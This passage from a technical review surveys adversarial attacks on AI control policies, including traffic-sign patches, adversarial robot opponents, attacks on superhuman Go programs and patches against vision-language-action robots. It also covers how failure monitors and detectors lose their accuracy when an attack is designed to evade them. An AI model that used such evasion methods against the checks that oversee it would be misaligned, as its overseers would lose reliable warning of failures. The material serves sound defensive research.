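Averages over single pictures can therefore mislead. One attack, with full access to the detector, hid the sign in 88.9% of pictures taken within 5 metres but in only 3.1% of those taken at 15 to 20 metres. It averaged 47.5%, but its estimated success rate against a system with memory was 5.2%. A stronger attack fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, so memory does not stop every hiding attack. When patches were transferred to unfamiliar public models, one method's estimated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a sign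 and 64.2% for creating a false one. Wang and colleagues did not try false-sign attacks on the commercial cars.

Memory can't be the whole explanation for the cars' resistance, because the one car without it resisted all six patches and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The cars' recognition models may differ too much from the public ones for the patches to work on them. The formula treats successive moments as independent, but a patch that works at one distance will probably work slightly closer too, so hiding may be easier than the formula predicts.

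The low test speed probably also helped the cars detect the signs. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph for safety, so the last 30 metres took about 13 seconds, compared with just over 2 seconds at 30 mph. If a car stores a sign after detecting it for one second, an attack with an independent 80% chance of working in each second would hide the sign throughout the approach about 5% of the time at 5 mph and 61% at 30 mph.

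### Altered observations and unusual opponents

Research on attacking controllers began with small changes to their observations. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reported such attacks on policies for four Atari games, in which the attacker had full access to the policy. All three training algorithms in the study produced vulnerable policies, although two produced more resistant ones than the third.

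*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, 2017) proposes a detector for these attacks. A second network predicts the next frame of the game, and the detector compares the actions the policy would choose for the predicted and real frames. A large difference suggests an attack. The method depends on the second network being unaffected by changes designed to fool the policy, so an attacker who knows about the detector could try to fool both networks.

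Attackers often can't alter a robot's sensor readings and can only act where the robot will observe them. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied this threat in simulated contests between two robots, using trial and error to train an attacker to beat a fixed victim. The attacker could observe the victim's actions but not the inside of its network. Training the attacker took less than 3% as many steps as training the victim.

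In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while an adversarial one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent with a fixed value, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary but did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. The adversary therefore won through what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it.

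The attack was much less successful in sumo contests between four-legged robots than between humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the victim is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of its observations. The opponent's joint positions amount to 24 numbers for a humanoid and 15 for a four-legged robot. The two bodies also differ in stability and other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of observations the opponent controls.

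### What atypical activations reveal

Gleave and colleagues also examined the victim's internal activations, which gives the most direct link between adversarial and OOD detection in control. They recorded 128 activations at each of 20,000 time steps against each opponent. To the activations from games against one ordinary opponent, they fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussians:

$$p(h) = \sum_{c=1}^{20} w_c\, \mathcal N(h;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c).$$

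Here $h$ is the vector of activations, and $w_c$ is the weight of each Gaussian. Like the Mahalanobis score, the model is used to detect unusual activations, which have a low $\log p(h)$. The adversarial opponents produced the lowest values. This suggests that a detector inside the victim could identify them, even though every observation was physically genuine.

Such a detector would also raise false alarms, because the density model can show that an opponent is unfamiliar but not whether it is dangerous. An opponent that moved at random produced activations almost as unlikely as the adversary's, but it won less than 1% of the time in the blocking game and in sumo. In humanoid sumo, even ordinary opponents not used to fit the model produced activations as unlikely as the random opponent's.

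Gleave and colleagues compared likelihoods without setting an alarm threshold, so their results don't show how many attacks a detector would catch at a given false-alarm rate, or whether it would raise the alarm before the victim fell. Their adversaries also earned reward only for winning, so they had no incentive to keep the victim's activations normal. An attacker with a copy of the victim could measure its activations and train an adversary with a penalty for unlikely ones. That adversary might still win, or it might have to give up the behaviour that confuses the victim.

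*Illusory Attacks* (2022) describes attacks on sequential decision-makers that are hard or impossible to detect statistically. If attacked and normal sequences follow the same distribution, no test based only on those sequences can do better than chance. An opponent that can only move its own body has less freedom than an attacker who can rewrite observations, so it may not be able to match the normal distribution.

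Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. They won in a different way, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

### Superhuman Go programs

A more capable system is not necessarily harder to attack. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

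The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by leading it into positions where a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones is in danger. KataGo does not detect the danger until too late. Searching further ahead helps only partly, as the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The attack also worked on other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out.

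Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the work of KataGo's developer, who had already added examples of the dangerous positions to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a new program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. The table shows how often adversaries won, and its last column covers games in which the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

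| Defence | Earlier adversaries | Adversary trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5%, with less search | 78% |

Further training raised the original adversary's win rate against the first defence from 0% to as much as 92%, and took 8% of the computation spent on the defence. The first two defences still made attacks harder. One new adversary beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when the program searched 4,096.

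Most of the new attacks again used ring-shaped groups. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, KataGo's developer explains that such groups are rare when the program plays against itself, so it has too few examples to learn from. The adversary uses legal moves to reach positions that training hardly covered. A novelty detector might flag some of these positions, but KataGo would still need to find the right move. The three defences were designed to make the program play correctly, not to detect the attack.

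*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network combining convolutional and transformer layers that reduced an adversary program's success rate from 70.4% to 23.9%. This is encouraging, but Tseng and colleagues had found that resistance to an existing adversary is weak evidence of resistance to one trained against the new network.

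### Patches against robot policies

Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are general-purpose robot policies, are vulnerable both to patches and to small changes across the whole image. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports attacks on the OpenVLA policy that use natural-looking patches. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) changed each pixel of the camera images by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) designed patches on one group of tasks and tested them on others. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) covers attackers who have partial information about the policy and see only the beginning of a run.

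| Source | Policy or task | Setting | Attacker's access | Normal success | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | OpenVLA | Simulation | Full | 76.5% | 0% |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | OpenVLA | Simulation | No internal access | 76.5% | 14.0% |
| Trinh and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | Simulation | Full | 96.5% | 18.2% |
| Trinh and colleagues | DeepThinkVLA | Simulation | Full | 93.0% | 49.8% |
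| Trinh and colleagues | RD-VLA | Simulation | Full | 89.2% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | π0, new tasks | Simulation | Public model | 91% | 24% |
| Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA | Real arm | Public model | 95% | 25% |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* | Moving a bottle | Real robot | Partial | 72% | 12% |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* | Moving a toy tiger | Real robot | Partial | 58% | 8% |

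Attacks have also worked on real robots, not only in simulation, although each result covers only one or two tasks, with 20 or 50 trials per condition. An attack's effect also depends on the policy. Two other patch attacks that reduced OpenVLA's success rate almost to zero left π0 with an average success rate of about 84% on new tasks.

Part of a patch's effect can come from its presence alone. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a patch with no adversarial pattern raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. An adversarial patch made without access to the policy's internals raised it to 86.0%, so most of the increase came from the pattern. On a real robot arm, placing the printed adversarial patch in the camera's view made the arm stop, and removing it let the arm resume its task.

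Resistance to random disturbances is also weak evidence of security. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 89.0% of runs when Trinh and colleagues added strong random noise to its camera images, but in only 18.2% under their deliberate attack. The attack requires control over every pixel, so they treat it as a worst-case test rather than a prediction of what a printed patch would do.

Many robots have several cameras, but fooling one can be enough to make a robot fail more often. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that an adversarial object visible to a single camera lowered task success by 14.3% to 18.6%. The drop was larger when that camera was on the robot's wrist than when it was above the scene, probably because the policy relies more on the wrist view.

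### Detectors under adaptive attack

The tests of failure monitors such as SAFE and VLA-FAIL described earlier involved no attacker. Trinh and colleagues tested two monitors against adaptive attacks. The first monitor checks whether the short plan that DeepThinkVLA writes before acting agrees with the instruction. When an attack replaced the object named in the plan, the check had an AUROC of 0.996. An attack redesigned to satisfy the check did as much damage and reduced the AUROC to 0.493, about chance. In a live test, the share of attacked runs the monitor flagged fell from 98.9% to 5.5%, slightly below its false-alarm rate on normal runs.

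The same check detected altered camera images poorly, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.69, even though the images had not been redesigned to evade it. The plan and the action both depend on the altered image, so they can remain consistent with each other even when both are wrong.

The second monitor computes the Mahalanobis distance of each action from the actions in normal runs of the same task. Trinh and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the robot completed the task without an alarm, so no monitor could have raised the success rate under attack, and neither monitor nor any weighted sum of the two did. The published rates imply that, under attack, the action monitor flagged about 24% of runs in which the robot failed the task and 15% of runs in which it completed the task, so it gave only a weak warning of failure. When the attack was also designed to keep the distance small,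 a combination of the two monitors detected it less well.

Wang and colleagues' detector compares the camera image with a source that a patch can't change, the sensors in the robot's joints. From the joint positions and the known position of the camera, it calculates where the arm should appear in the picture. It then finds where the policy's visual features resemble a robot, by comparing each region's Mahalanobis distance to typical robot features with its distance to typical background features. The score is

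$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\, d_k^2},$$

where $w_k$ is the share of the total robot resemblance found in region $k$, and $d_k$ is the distance from that region to the nearest place where the robot should be. If all the resemblance lies on the arm, $D$ is 0. If 10% of it lies on a patch ten regions away, $D$ is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 100}$, or about 3.2.

On seven patch attacks against OpenVLA, this joint-sensor detector had average AUROCs between 0.990 and 0.999. The nearest-neighbour score, which needs no joint sensors, had AUROCs of 0.942 to 0.994 on the same attacks, and 0.998 to 1.000 on the patches for π0, which looked more irregular. But when the attack was a realistic picture of a second robot arm, its AUROC fell to 0.781 for OpenVLA and 0.713 for π0, compared with 0.974 and 0.950 for the joint-sensor detector. These tests did not include an adaptive attack on the nearest-neighbour score.

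After an alarm, the system makes the policy ignore the suspicious parts of the image. In simulation, this raised π0's average success under the most damaging patch from 21% to 89%, close to its normal 92%. On the real arm, the detector flagged all 20 attacks, and the robot completed 16 of the 20 runs, compared with 5 without the defence.

Wang and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks, one designed to preserve the robot's visual features and the other to keep $D$ low using full knowledge of the detector. In both cases, stronger efforts to avoid detection weakened the attack until it did no more harm than a patch of random noise. This is better evidence than exists for most detectors in this field, but both attacks were variants of one method, tested on a single policy and one group of simulated tasks. Other researchers could still find stronger attacks, as they did for many image and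 graph defences.

The defence also relies on trustworthy joint sensors and an accurately calibrated camera. It covers only attacks that disturb how the policy perceives the robot. A patch that made the policy mistake one object for another could leave the robot's apparent position unchanged, so $D$ would stay low while the arm reached for the wrong object.
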